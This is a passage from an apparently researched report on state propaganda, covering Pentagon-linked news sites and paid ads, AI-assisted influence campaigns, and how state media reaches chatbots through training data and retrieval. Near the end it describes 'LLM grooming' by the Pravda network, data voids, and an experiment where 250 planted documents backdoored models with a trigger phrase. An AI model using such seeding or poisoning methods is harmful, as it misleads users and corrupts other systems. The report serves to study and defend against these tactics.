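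|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 63% | 47% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The reviewers make a real difference at 100 items a day but almost none at 10,000, when checking everything would take 125 of them. If they divided their time equally among the 10,000, each item would get about 14 seconds. Even with full review, an escape on any given day would be more likely than not. Six minutes per item may also be too little for an AI conversation with 37 factual claims. A promise of human oversight therefore means little without a limit on volume or a statement of how many items people will read.

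### Is distribution the real limit?

Several writers think fears about cheap content overlook how hard it is to reach people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that AI is persuasive but doubts that this translates easily into influence. Linch (2026) takes a similar view in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuasion works outside studies. Bengio and colleagues add that AI companies investigating influence operations have found little sign that people shared the content widely, and that only about 1 per cent of the material flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated.

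They are probably right about the average item. The small audience of the Pentagon's covert accounts in 2022 had little to do with a shortage of posts. But Tadepalli's conclusion is too strong, because an effect of a point or two would be nearly impossible to detect in an election. Nobody has measured the effect of even the well-documented campaign against Chinese vaccines. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), DiResta accepted that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but still treated the effect on public opinion as an open question.

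The argument about distribution also applies more to persuasion than to containment. A sponsor who needs to change millions of minds has to win attention repeatedly, but a message can reach the sponsor's own public if one intermediary with a large audience picks it up once. Producing more items creates more chances for this to happen. The yacht story reached members of Congress from a website few Americans had heard of.

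Daepp and colleagues found that fear of lawsuits and damaged reputations also restrained people who made political content in India. These creators often let viewers see that they had used AI, or used it to praise their own side. A foreign intelligence service using false names has much less to fear from Indian courts or customers, so these risks mainly restrain the people with the least reason to hide their identities. The study also found that whether a message caught on depended on local knowledge.

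### Using AI to contain messages

AI could also help sponsors keep messages from spreading beyond their intended audience by tailoring them to each district, which used to be too expensive. A post about one district's water supply, in the local dialect, is less likely to interest anyone in California than a general post praising the United States. Tailoring could limit this spread even if it makes the messages only slightly more persuasive, as may be the case. Bengio and colleagues report that some studies find personalised messages about three percentage points more effective, while others find little or no benefit.

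Automated checks could cover a volume of content too large for human reviewers. Before release, a model could hold back any item that mentions American politics or seems likely to appeal to American readers. If this check prevented 99 per cent of escapes, the chance of at least one among 10,000 items would fall back to about 10 per cent. After release, an agent could monitor the audience's location and stop promoting a post when too many of its readers were American. But a single model would have the same blind spots on every item, so its failures would tend to cluster, and it couldn't withdraw screenshots of a post. In the request Biddle quotes, the command asks for scale and speed but doesn't mention such checks.

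Narrow targeting also makes oversight harder. Outside researchers could examine the American accounts of 2022 partly because the posts were public. If an agent sent each message only to its intended recipient, fewer Americans would see their government's propaganda by accident, but fewer journalists and researchers would see it too. Congress would then depend almost entirely on what the Pentagon chose to report.

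## The Pentagon's news websites and paid advertising, 2023 to 2026

Social media companies already sell a simpler kind of targeting, which lets advertisers choose the countries where a post appears. Since 2023 a network of news websites linked to the Pentagon has apparently used such advertising, instead of fake accounts, to find readers. The sites descend from a programme that Congress tried to close in 2014.

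### The Trans-Regional Web Initiative

In October 2008 US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) invited bids for the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, a set of news websites for foreign readers that commanders could use in the war on terrorism. General Dynamics IT, later the main contractor for the military's fake accounts, won the contract in September 2009. The contract was worth $10 million in its first year, and the annual cost eventually rose to $22 million. DiResta and Perrino count ten sites, including Al-Shorfa for the Gulf states, Mawtani for Iraq and Central Asia Online. All ten disclosed that the American military was behind them.

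The designers made the sites look like ordinary news outlets. *When Military Public Relations Professionals Enter the News Business*, a study of the programme's Southeast European Times, found that the site excelled as public relations but was flawed as a news website. Local newspapers and news aggregators around the world also carried articles from Central Asia Online, and their readers may not have seen the disclosure.

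In 2013 GAO criticised the programme for poor coordination with embassies and the State Department. The House of Representatives voted 238 to 185 against cutting $19.7 million from it, according to The Durango Herald. When the Senate then moved to close the sites, the White House objected that they were the Pentagon's "only synchronized online influence effort" able to challenge extremist propaganda, as Roll Call reported in *White House Wants to Keep Pentagon Propaganda Websites* (2013). Congress nevertheless banned spending on the programme in the defence law for 2014. The law made an exception of $2 million for ending the contract and transferring some of its capabilities to other parts of the military, according to text quoted by EurasiaNet.

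The Pentagon read the ban narrowly. In a memo of 27 February, *Guidance on Geographic Combatant Command Online Influence Activities*, Lumpkin (2014) told SOCOM to end the programme but let the regional commands "retain the website names and URL addresses". The commands had to run and fund the sites themselves and concentrate on operational and tactical aims. This reading was defensible because Congress had banned one programme, not online influence work in general, but it meant that the vote to defund the sites removed only their central budget.

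US Africa Command had shut its two sites by February 2015, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOD shutters two 'influence' websites covering Africa* (2015), and a few of the contractor's former staff found work at Russia's Sputnik. That year Congress began to loosen its limits on the Pentagon's online messaging because it wanted a stronger response to Islamic State, according to FAS's *DoD Gets Go-Ahead to Counter Islamic State Messaging*. By early 2017 several of the old sites had returned under new names. Mawtani became Diyaruna, Al-Shorfa became Al-Mashareq, and Central Asia Online split into three regional outlets.

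### From naming the military to naming the government

The renamed sites still identified US Central Command (CENTCOM) as their sponsor, but usually only on an "About" page. Their Instagram, Twitter and Telegram accounts had no obvious disclosure. After *Unheard Voice* drew attention to them in 2022, the operators of the surviving sites replaced CENTCOM's name with a reference to the US government's budget.

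Al-Fassel, in Arabic, and Pishtaz News, in Persian, launched in 2023 and have used the vaguer wording from the start. According to The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (2026), readers have to click an "About" link at the bottom of the page to find it. On YouTube they have to expand a section of the account page, and the Instagram accounts have no disclosure.

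Revie's doctoral thesis, *Contemporary Conflict and the Online Information Environment* (2015), studied the original sites. In a passage that The Intercept quotes, Revie argued that the sites' design let the Pentagon "credibly claim full transparency" while leaving readers to find out for themselves who published them. The criticism applies more strongly to the newer sites, whose disclosure does not name the military.

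CENTCOM Citadel, a similar site with much the same design, names the Pentagon at the bottom of its homepage, so the other sites' vagueness is a choice. Nobody has publicly explained why they do not name it too.

### How DiResta connected the sites

DiResta started from Al-Fassel and Pishtaz and looked for other sites built with the same tools. By May 2026 she had confirmed a network of seven sites.

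| Site | Languages | Main audience or subject | Google tag shared with Al-Mashareq | Ads found on Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Fassel | Arabic, English | Iran and its allies, Gaza | No | Yes |
| Pishtaz News | Persian, English | Iran | Yes | Yes |
| Entorno Diario | Spanish, English, Portuguese | Latin America, especially China's role there | No | No |
| Kontur Novosti | Russian | Russian speakers, including Ukrainians | Yes | Yes |
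| GlobalWatch | Several, including Ukrainian, Tagalog and Korean | Security and defence | No | Yes |
| BlueShift News | English | Space | Yes | Yes |
| Focus News | Several | Indo-Pacific | Yes | No |

She first examined the sites' code. Their page addresses contain "gc_" and a number, and each page's code includes a version label such as "gc1_2.7.0". The numbers run from one to nine, but two and five are missing, so there may be two more sites. The labels are good evidence that one developer built the network, because unrelated publishers who bought the same web template would be unlikely to number their sites in a single series. The labels do not identify the developer or the customer.

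A Google tag connects the network to the military. Website owners use Google Tag Manager to control the software that measures visits and advertising, and each set of tags has its own code. DiResta found the same code on four of the seven sites and on Al-Mashareq, which had openly named CENTCOM as its sponsor. Anyone can copy a code from a public page, but the tag's owner could then run software on the copier's website. Shared management is more likely, but the manager could be a contractor that uses one tag for several customers' sites.

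The third piece of evidence covers all seven sites. In Google's searchable record of verified advertisers, DiResta found General Dynamics IT running ads for every site in the network and for CENTCOM Citadel, which names the Pentagon. Entorno Diario was already offline by then, so its entry presumably reflected older ads. General Dynamics IT had also built the 2009 websites that the network appears to succeed.

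DiResta cautions that paying for an ad does not show who ordered the articles, who edited them or which command approved the work, and she had not identified the contract. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that CENTCOM was most likely behind Al-Fassel and Pishtaz. The Pishtaz account on X supports this, since it follows only three others and two of them are CENTCOM's. But Latin America, Ukraine and the Pacific lie outside CENTCOM's region, so other commands may be paying for some of the sites. CENTCOM and the Pentagon did not answer The Intercept's questions. Military sponsorship of the network is very likely, but the chain of command behind it is unknown.

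### Mostly true, and always about China

DiResta recovered 553 pages that Entorno Diario published between July 2023 and September 2025. About 70 per cent mentioned China or Chinese organisations, and none seemed to present China's activities in Latin America favourably. She says it appears to be the first site of this kind aimed at the region, though the original programme had already run one there, Info Sur Hoy.

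DiResta more closely checked 42 articles that the site had promoted on X. With two language models, she extracted the quotations and factual claims and compared them with other sources. The only major error she found was in an article that confused Colombia's Gulf Clan with Mexico's Gulf Cartel. Because she chose promoted articles, the audit is a better guide to what people saw on X than to the whole site.

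The slant came from the choice of subjects and from how writers connected facts. One article linked a murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital. Each statement in the article was true. The hospital was more than two years late, so an ambulance had taken the victim to one further away. But the article gave readers little reason to think that the delay had caused her death.

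The audit has little on the other six sites, and The Intercept reported worse examples from the Middle Eastern ones. Al-Fassel described Yemen's Houthi movement as "crippled" and able to offer Iran only "verbal support", and the next day the Houthis fired cruise missiles at Israel. The site also quoted an energy analyst, Umud Shokri, who had never spoken to it and did not know it was connected to the American government. Two specialists said the newsreader in one Al-Fassel video was probably made with generative AI. One noted that he hardly blinked, and the other noticed oddities in his skin, hands and teeth.

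Readers could not easily judge the writers either. DiResta listed 55 names in bylines across the network and could not verify 31 of them. Some of the others were real journalists, including contributors to Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, and about a third of Entorno Diario's articles came from the news agency Agence France-Presse. At least one byline looks like a joke, since "Aurora Lane" is a journalist in the science fiction film *Passengers*. An unverified name may still belong to a real freelancer who has published little else or needs a pseudonym for safety. A reporter in Iran or Venezuela would have good reason to conceal their name when working for the American military, but that doesn't justify concealing the sponsor.

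### 67 million views

The network's main accounts on X received more than 67 million views in total. Entorno Diario received over 56 million of these from 227 posts, an average of nearly 250,000 per post, although it had few followers. The site's English account carried similar material, but its 135 posts received 2,426 views, about 18 each.

DiResta concludes that someone paid to promote the Spanish posts. This is an inference, because X has no comprehensive public archive of ads, but the evidence for it is strong. One post could get millions of views and the next almost none. She found only a few dozen outside accounts linking to the network's sites, far too few to explain the millions of views, and no sign of the fake accounts that the military had used before 2022. The people who replied to the posts appeared to be real.

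The view counts overstate how many people read the ads. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so one person may account for several views, and many users scroll past an ad without reading it. The totals show that the sponsor could buy exposure on a large scale, but not that anyone in Latin America thought worse of China afterwards.

### Readers who asked Grok

Some people who saw the posts were suspicious. One asked Entorno Diario in Spanish who was paying to advertise its post, and a Persian speaker remarked that Pishtaz seemed "strangely promoted". On at least one post, X users added a Community Note, a label that gives context on misleading material. They blamed *bodegas*, or bot farms, belonging to supporters of the government. They were right that the campaign was organised but did not identify its sponsor.

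Other users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, to fact-check Entorno Diario's posts. DiResta counted about 31 such requests from 24 users. One person used Grok over four posts to challenge the site's claim that Chinese demand was driving deforestation in Bolivia, and concluded that cattle farming was the main cause. Grok was useful here because it helped a reader test an article's slant as well as its facts.

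Grok did not identify the American government as the sponsor in any of the answers DiResta reviewed. She attributes this more to the question people asked than to a fault in the chatbot. When asked whether a post is true, Grok evaluates the claims in it, and most of these claims were accurate. Checking them does not require looking up who published the post, and the disclosure was on a different website, reached through a link.

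This explanation works less well for the reader who repeatedly asked whether Al-Fassel was "Zionist". That reader wanted to know who was behind the site, and its "About" page would have helped to answer the question. The reader had noticed a real bias but blamed Israel for it. Weak disclosure can thus damage the reputation of a third country, and Israel might reasonably object to being blamed for propaganda that Washington paid for.

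### La Tilde

In June 2026 The Intercept revealed another site, La Tilde, which is outside the network of seven, in *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (Biddle, 2026). Development of the site, named after the Spanish accent mark, began early that year. It publishes in Spanish and English and mixes personal finance advice with praise for American military operations. One article called the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "The Perfect Operation" and cited information "obtained exclusively by La Tilde". The site's "About" page carries the same disclosure as Al-Fassel's, word for word.

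A defence official whom Biddle did not name said La Tilde was a messaging platform for Special Operations Command South, which runs special forces missions in Latin America and the Caribbean. The command's spokesman, Trevor Wild, replied with the text of the "About" page and would not comment further. US Southern Command, which oversees military activity in the region, denied funding or operating La Tilde or having "any official association" with it.

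The two replies do not necessarily conflict. Special Operations Command South works under Southern Command but also belongs to SOCOM, which could have supplied the money. The denial therefore rules out one sponsor but not the one the official named. Wild's reply is harder to read as a denial, because a command with no connection to the site could have said so. Still, the evidence linking his command to the site comes mainly from one anonymous source.

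Some of La Tilde's text appears to be AI-generated. Biddle ran articles through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which flagged several. Such detectors sometimes flag human writing, so a positive result for a single article is weak evidence. The evidence that the site used AI-generated images is stronger. One file name included part of the prompt used to make the image, and the illustrations included a diploma covered in garbled lettering and a White House with several columns missing. The site claims to employ "dozens of freelance reporters and content creators" but names none.

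Brooking suggested that La Tilde's operators meant to build an audience with generic articles and then add propaganda. The Russia-linked operators of DC Weekly had similarly used rewritten news as cover for a few invented stories. Brooking also thought the work was lazy and the AI was bad. There is no public evidence that La Tilde has attracted many readers.

Americans can easily read the site's English edition. The edition may have a legitimate purpose, since English is the official language of Jamaica, Guyana and several other countries in the command's region. But an English article praising a raid ordered by an American president covers something on which American voters have to judge their own government. If it spread in the United States, it would influence domestic politics more than an article about Chinese mining would.

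### How many Americans saw the posts?

Nobody has published figures for the network's American readership. DiResta gives total views but no breakdown by country, and The Intercept found only scattered examples. On 27 March 2026 a user of FreeRepublic, a conservative American message board, shared an Al-Fassel article claiming that Iran's alliance had collapsed. Al-Fassel articles also appear as citations in an academic journal, a report by Sweden's defence research agency and several entries in Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. A citation in a respected journal may reach few people, but it gives the article credibility that it could not get from the site alone.

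Even a tiny American share of the 67 million views on X could be a large number. For illustration, 0.1 per cent would be 67,000 views and 1 per cent would be 670,000, though the true share could be lower or higher than either. Any American views of Entorno Diario were almost certainly of its Spanish posts, because its English account had so few views. Tens of millions of people in the United States speak Spanish, so writing in Spanish would not have kept the posts from an American audience.

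The operators seem aware of the problem. They label the English pages of Al-Fassel and Pishtaz "en_GB", for British English. Revie noticed the same label on the original sites and thought SOCOM wanted to avoid any suggestion that it was addressing Americans. The label may help show what the operators intended, but readers in the United States can still open the pages. The operators of Al-Mashareq more effectively limited access by blocking its Facebook page for users in the United States.

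### Does advertising keep propaganda abroad?

In principle, an advertiser has much more control over who sees a message than the operator of a fake account does, because an advertiser can restrict paid views to particular countries, while anyone may come across a public post. On Meta's platforms, the operators aimed Al-Fassel's ads at Lebanon, Yemen and Egypt, and Kontur Novosti's at regions of Ukraine including Kharkiv and Odesa. An advertiser can also stop promoting a message. On X, the audience largely disappeared whenever the promotion seemed to end, whereas a rumour may keep spreading after its author has lost interest.

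However, the evidence for this control comes mostly from Meta. The 67 million views were on X, where outsiders cannot see which countries the advertiser chose. The American share of those views may have been very small if the operators excluded the United States, as USAGM requires its own staff to do, but it could have been substantial if they selected Spanish speakers without restricting the location. Targeting by country is also imperfect, because platforms have to estimate where users are, and it determines only who is shown the ad. A reader in Bogotá can send the article to a relative in Miami, who can open it too.

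Advertising gives a sponsor better control over who sees its messages than fake accounts do, but it also increases the audience so much that more Americans can see them even when a smaller share of the views is American. If just one in a thousand of the network's roughly 67 million views came from the United States, that would be 67,000 American views. A campaign of fake accounts that got 100,000 views would match that number only if two-thirds of them were American.

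On balance, advertising is the better method for a military that wants to limit exposure at home, if it excludes the United States from the ads' targeting and checks the results. Advertising also leaves records, which is how DiResta found the contractor. But it doesn't make the sponsor any clearer to readers. Meta flagged several of the network's ads for running without a required disclaimer, and to most people a paid post from an unfamiliar news site still looks like an ordinary publisher's ad.

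## State propaganda in chatbot answers, 2024 to 2026

An advertiser can choose the countries where an ad appears but has little control over which machines access the page it links to. The text of any public web page can end up in a chatbot's answer through training data (the text a model learns from) or through retrieval.

### Training data and retrieval

Much training data comes from crawlers, programs that follow links across the web and save copies of pages. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, gathers roughly 2 billion items in each monthly release, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). Developers filter the copies, remove duplicates and train a model to predict how each text continues. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights usually don't record which page a claim came from, so the model can't reliably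 trace the claim to a government. A developer who later discovers that a page was propaganda can't simply delete its influence from the model.

Retrieval starts when a user asks a question. The chatbot runs a web search, copies text from some of the results into the model's input and generates an answer from it, usually with links. Retrieval is easier to correct, because a developer can block a bad site immediately.

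Neither route preserves the original target audience, because a chatbot's answer depends on what the user asks, not on whom the writer had in mind. Legal barriers may not keep audiences separate either. The European Union blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, but The Insider reported that Reporters Without Borders got ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to reproduce material from sanctioned outlets in tests in June and August 2026. The testers had asked for the material, so the exposure was not accidental, but the tests show that a chatbot can pass on the contents of a blocked website.

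The sponsor's name can also easily get lost when other sites reprint its articles. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found ChatGPT citing an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reprinted. According to The Insider, this happened in three languages, and the chatbot listed the article alongside verified media. Newspapers once reprinted CIA stories in much the same way, but an editor had to accept each one.

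### Chinese state media in training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) presents six studies of how state media influences models through training data. Five of them concern China. The researchers began with text they knew the Chinese state had shaped: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call this text state-coordinated media.

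In the first study they looked for the same text in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. They counted two documents that shared enough five-word sequences as a match. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents matched (1.64 per cent), about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked every official Chinese website would still collect most of this text.

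OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised the material. The researchers gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models closely reproduced the other ten in between 3 and almost 10 per cent of cases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models were trained on the phrases, but it does not show that the phrases changed their answers on politics.

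The third study tested this by further training copies of Llama 2, a small open model that had seen very little Chinese. Each copy was trained on one of three collections: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects and dates, or ordinary Chinese web text. The researchers then asked 144 questions about China and compared each copy's answers with the original model's. When asked in Chinese, a copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the training had made no difference.

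All three collections made the model more favourable, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. All the texts were in Chinese and the two news collections covered similar events, so language and subject cannot fully explain the result. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China "is a democratic country". The slant also appeared in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese used in training.

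This is the only one of the six studies that shows state media causing a change in a model, but it does not show how large the change is in commercial chatbots. The 80 per cent figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more. The propaganda also came at the end of the model's training, and later examples tend to have more influence. Commercial developers mix such articles with a vast amount of other text, then train the model further on how to respond to users.

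### The same question in two languages

If Chinese state media influence commercial models, those models should give answers more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers. Nine research assistants then compared the answers without knowing the original language of each. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance.

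A larger version with a language model as the judge gave similar results.

| Model | Share of Chinese-language answers judged more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern.

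These two studies show that the language of a question affects the answer, because the researchers changed only the language. The studies don't show that state media cause the difference. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English, whatever their government publishes. Censorship could also produce the difference by removing criticism from the Chinese web. That would still be state influence, but filtering out official articles would not remove it.

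The sixth study looked beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its national language, so that one government's media policy could plausibly affect most of the text in that language. The researchers put 4,941 questions about these countries to four models. Where the press was less free, the models tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little or were slightly less favourable in the national language. The pattern also held when the comparison language was Spanish or Chinese instead of English. This is a correlation, and countries with a free press differ from those without one in many other ways, including how much people write online.

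The models in the main tests are now old, but Waight and colleagues replicated the second, fourth and sixth studies on the newest models available at publication. They acknowledge that no single study is conclusive, but state media control explains the six results together better than any other explanation they considered.

Chinese officials wrote the scripts for newspaper readers in China, but a student in Singapore who asks a chatbot in Chinese about the Communist Party may now receive an answer that partly reflects those scripts. The researchers believe this influence has so far been unintentional, which would make it spillover. But now that the effect is known, other governments have a reason to influence chatbots deliberately.

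### From 39 to 93 per cent

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how much state media appears in training data across far more countries. The researchers searched FineWeb, another open dataset built from Common Crawl, for the web addresses of state outlets and extracted 118 million articles in 114 languages. About half are repeats, because Common Crawl often saves the same page in several releases. Their definition of "state media" includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets whose content a government controls.

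In the English data, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025, mainly because independent state outlets shrank as a share of all English pages. State media of both kinds made up 0.36 per cent of all English pages in 2013, peaked at about 0.6 per cent in 2017 and fell to 0.19 per cent in 2025. Multiplying the two sets of figures shows that controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of all English pages, while independent state outlets fell from about 0.22 to 0.01 per cent.

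The change came in two jumps. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. From late 2024 independent pages fell several-fold and controlled pages changed much less, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking crawlers. The second jump was therefore due more to outlets like the BBC blocking crawlers than to any effort by Russia or China. Those publishers have good commercial reasons to stop AI companies from using their work for free, which don't apply to governments that want to spread a message.

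The figures depend partly on how American broadcasters are classified. The researchers used labels from State Media Monitor, a database that reclassified USAGM, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled in 2025. They applied the 2025 labels to every year, so even Voice of America articles from 2013 count as controlled. The United States supplied 15.7 million English pages, more than any other country, and 58.3 per cent of them count as controlled because of the reclassification. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises over time, from 33 to 82 per cent, so the reclassification affects the level but explains little of the trend.

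State media make up much more of the available text in some smaller languages. They account for 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages, 8.3 per cent of the Turkmen and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian. These figures include independent broadcasters, but in Uyghur and Belarusian more than half of the state media pages come from controlled outlets. In Chinese the share is 0.2 per cent, compared with the 1.64 per cent that Waight and colleagues found. The two teams used different datasets, but the main reason for the difference is probably that Li's team counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight's team also found copies elsewhere.

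### When a chatbot reads one government's news

Li's team also tested retrieval by giving four models state media articles with each question about which country a disputed territory belongs to. The 720 questions covered 251 territories and were in English and the claimants' languages. In one version, the articles came only from the country whose language the question was in, so a Russian-language question about Crimea came with articles from Russian outlets.

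Articles in English, which states publish mainly for foreigners, changed the models' answers most. The researchers measured how much more often a model's answers matched Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls a territory than in the languages of its rivals. With English-language state media, this relative gap exceeded 100 per cent for two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. The gap was smaller when the models were given articles in the same countries' own languages. The experiment could not show whether this was because the material for foreigners is more slanted or because the models give more weight to English text.

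Supplying articles from all the claimants at once made the answers more consistent across languages but reduced their agreement with Wikipedia. Retrieving state media reduced this agreement in 8 of 16 settings and increased it in 2, whereas retrieving Wikipedia articles increased it in 7 of 8. Wikipedia is a convenient standard for who owns a territory but not a neutral one, so lower agreement does not always mean a worse answer.

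The experiment shows cause and effect, since the researchers chose what each model read. But it used older models and restricted them to state media, while an ordinary chatbot can search the whole web. The result is most relevant to subjects on which almost all the available material comes from one government's outlets.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a Russia-linked group of websites, publishes heavily on such subjects. It has about 150 sites, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and copies its articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. ISD counted up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, compared with about 6,000 a day in 2024, Pulse-Z reported. The French agency Viginum found that links to the sites had been systematically added to Wikipedia articles, according to Riddle.

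In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots more than people. It called this "LLM grooming". Researchers infer this aim from the network's behaviour, mainly the huge volume of copied material, not from any internal plan.

Several organisations have since tested how often chatbots repeat or cite Russian propaganda. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, used false claims from the Pravda network. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* gives NewsGuard's full results, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* is a reply to NewsGuard. ISD counted citations of outlets and websites linked to the Russian state. The think tank Demos studied claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned group created by Yevgeny Prigozhin. Miller, who co-wrote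 the Demos report, summarises it in *AI Manipulation*. The most recent audit is the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

| Audit | Answers tested | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | From 10 chatbots | False claims from Pravda sites | 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it, 18% gave no answer |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 416 from 4 chatbots | 13 prompts, some on obscure claims and some on widely debunked ones | 5% supported the claim, 8% cited a Pravda site |
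| ISD, October 2025 | 300 | The war in Ukraine, in neutral and slanted wording | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 from 5 models | Claims from one sanctioned group | 17% served the group's aim, 31% used its claims without flagging the source |
| GDI, October 2026 | 128 from each of 2 models | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% repeated the claim |

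The figures range from 5 to 71 per cent partly because the audits counted different things. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer attributed the claim to Russia and added a warning. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it, or about 20 per cent of all its answers. For Mistral Large, the figures were 48 per cent and about 34 per cent. Demos found outright rebuttals in 52 per cent of answers, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

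### Empty searches or deliberate seeding?

The choice of questions explains much of the remaining difference. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, the chatbots cited Pravda sites 34 times, almost always when answering narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered. Only four of those answers used the sites to support a false claim. The researchers attributed the citations to "data voids", subjects with few reliable pages, and found little evidence of successful grooming. They also criticised NewsGuard for relying on obscure prompts and not publishing the full set.

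The audit is right that a user with ordinary questions would seldom encounter these sites, but its argument against grooming is weaker. The argument is that if grooming worked, chatbots would cite the network on all kinds of subjects. But an operator who wanted to influence chatbots through retrieval would do best to publish on subjects that no other sources covered, and citations would then cluster on those subjects. A June 2025 Lawfare article by NewsGuard's editor treats data voids and deliberate seeding as working together. The audit is better evidence of how rarely the tactic succeeds than of whether anyone is attempting it.

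GDI's audit gives an example of a void in news coverage. GDI asked chatbots whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. According to GDI it had not, so mainstream media had nothing to report, while Russian state media announced a capture. Claude attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's answers ranged across eight attempts from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact. A journalist could fill this void by reporting that the village had not fallen, but nobody can do that for every invented event.

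Blocking sites may not be enough either. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites had appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with the list they appeared for only one. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 and 13. The sample is small, but the most likely explanation is that the claims had already spread to sites that were not on the list. Demos found a similar pattern: chatbots cited content from the sanctioned group it studied through 437 different links.

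How users phrase their questions also affects the results. In ISD's audit, chatbots cited Russian sources in just over 10 per cent of answers to neutral questions and about 25 per cent of answers to the most manipulative ones, according to The Odessa Journal. Results also vary widely between developers' models. An Estonian benchmark put 75 questions in three languages to 60 models, and Claude models scored highest while Mistral's models ranked in the bottom third. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* notes that a Claude model also did the scoring, though disinformation experts validated the scoring.

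All these tests used questions written by researchers, so they can't show how often ordinary users receive propaganda. Web traffic provides partial evidence. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports an estimate of at least 300,000 visits from chatbots to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last three months of 2025. The figure excludes people who read an answer without clicking a link, and it includes people who asked for RT by name.

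### Has Pravda reached the training data?

DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, found 37 English-language articles from the Pravda network in Common Crawl's archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects these articles to skew future models, but 40,000 pages are a tiny part of the archive, and developers may filter them out.

The lab could not test Pravda's effect directly, because the training data for the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023, before most of Pravda's articles were published. It tested older propaganda instead. Given the opening sentence of an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word. The web archive Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model could not reproduce anything from a fake Russian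 news site with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, so a text's presence in Common Crawl does not guarantee that a model can reproduce it.

Website design also affects which propaganda Common Crawl archives. Several sites run by Chinese public relations firms used JavaScript to load their articles. Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript, so it saved empty pages, and the firms accidentally kept their own propaganda out of the archive. Press releases on the same sites were in plain text, and the model could recite one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

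DFRLab also cites an experiment from October 2025 in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of up to 13 billion parameters. The documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a secret trigger phrase. Changing the answers ordinary users get about Ukraine is much harder, because the planted pages are mixed with all the other training data on the subject.

Some developers already filter state propaganda out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions. NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding domains, so blocklists need constant updating. Blocklists also miss copies on other sites, and Waight's first study suggests these copies could be most of the material.

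### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

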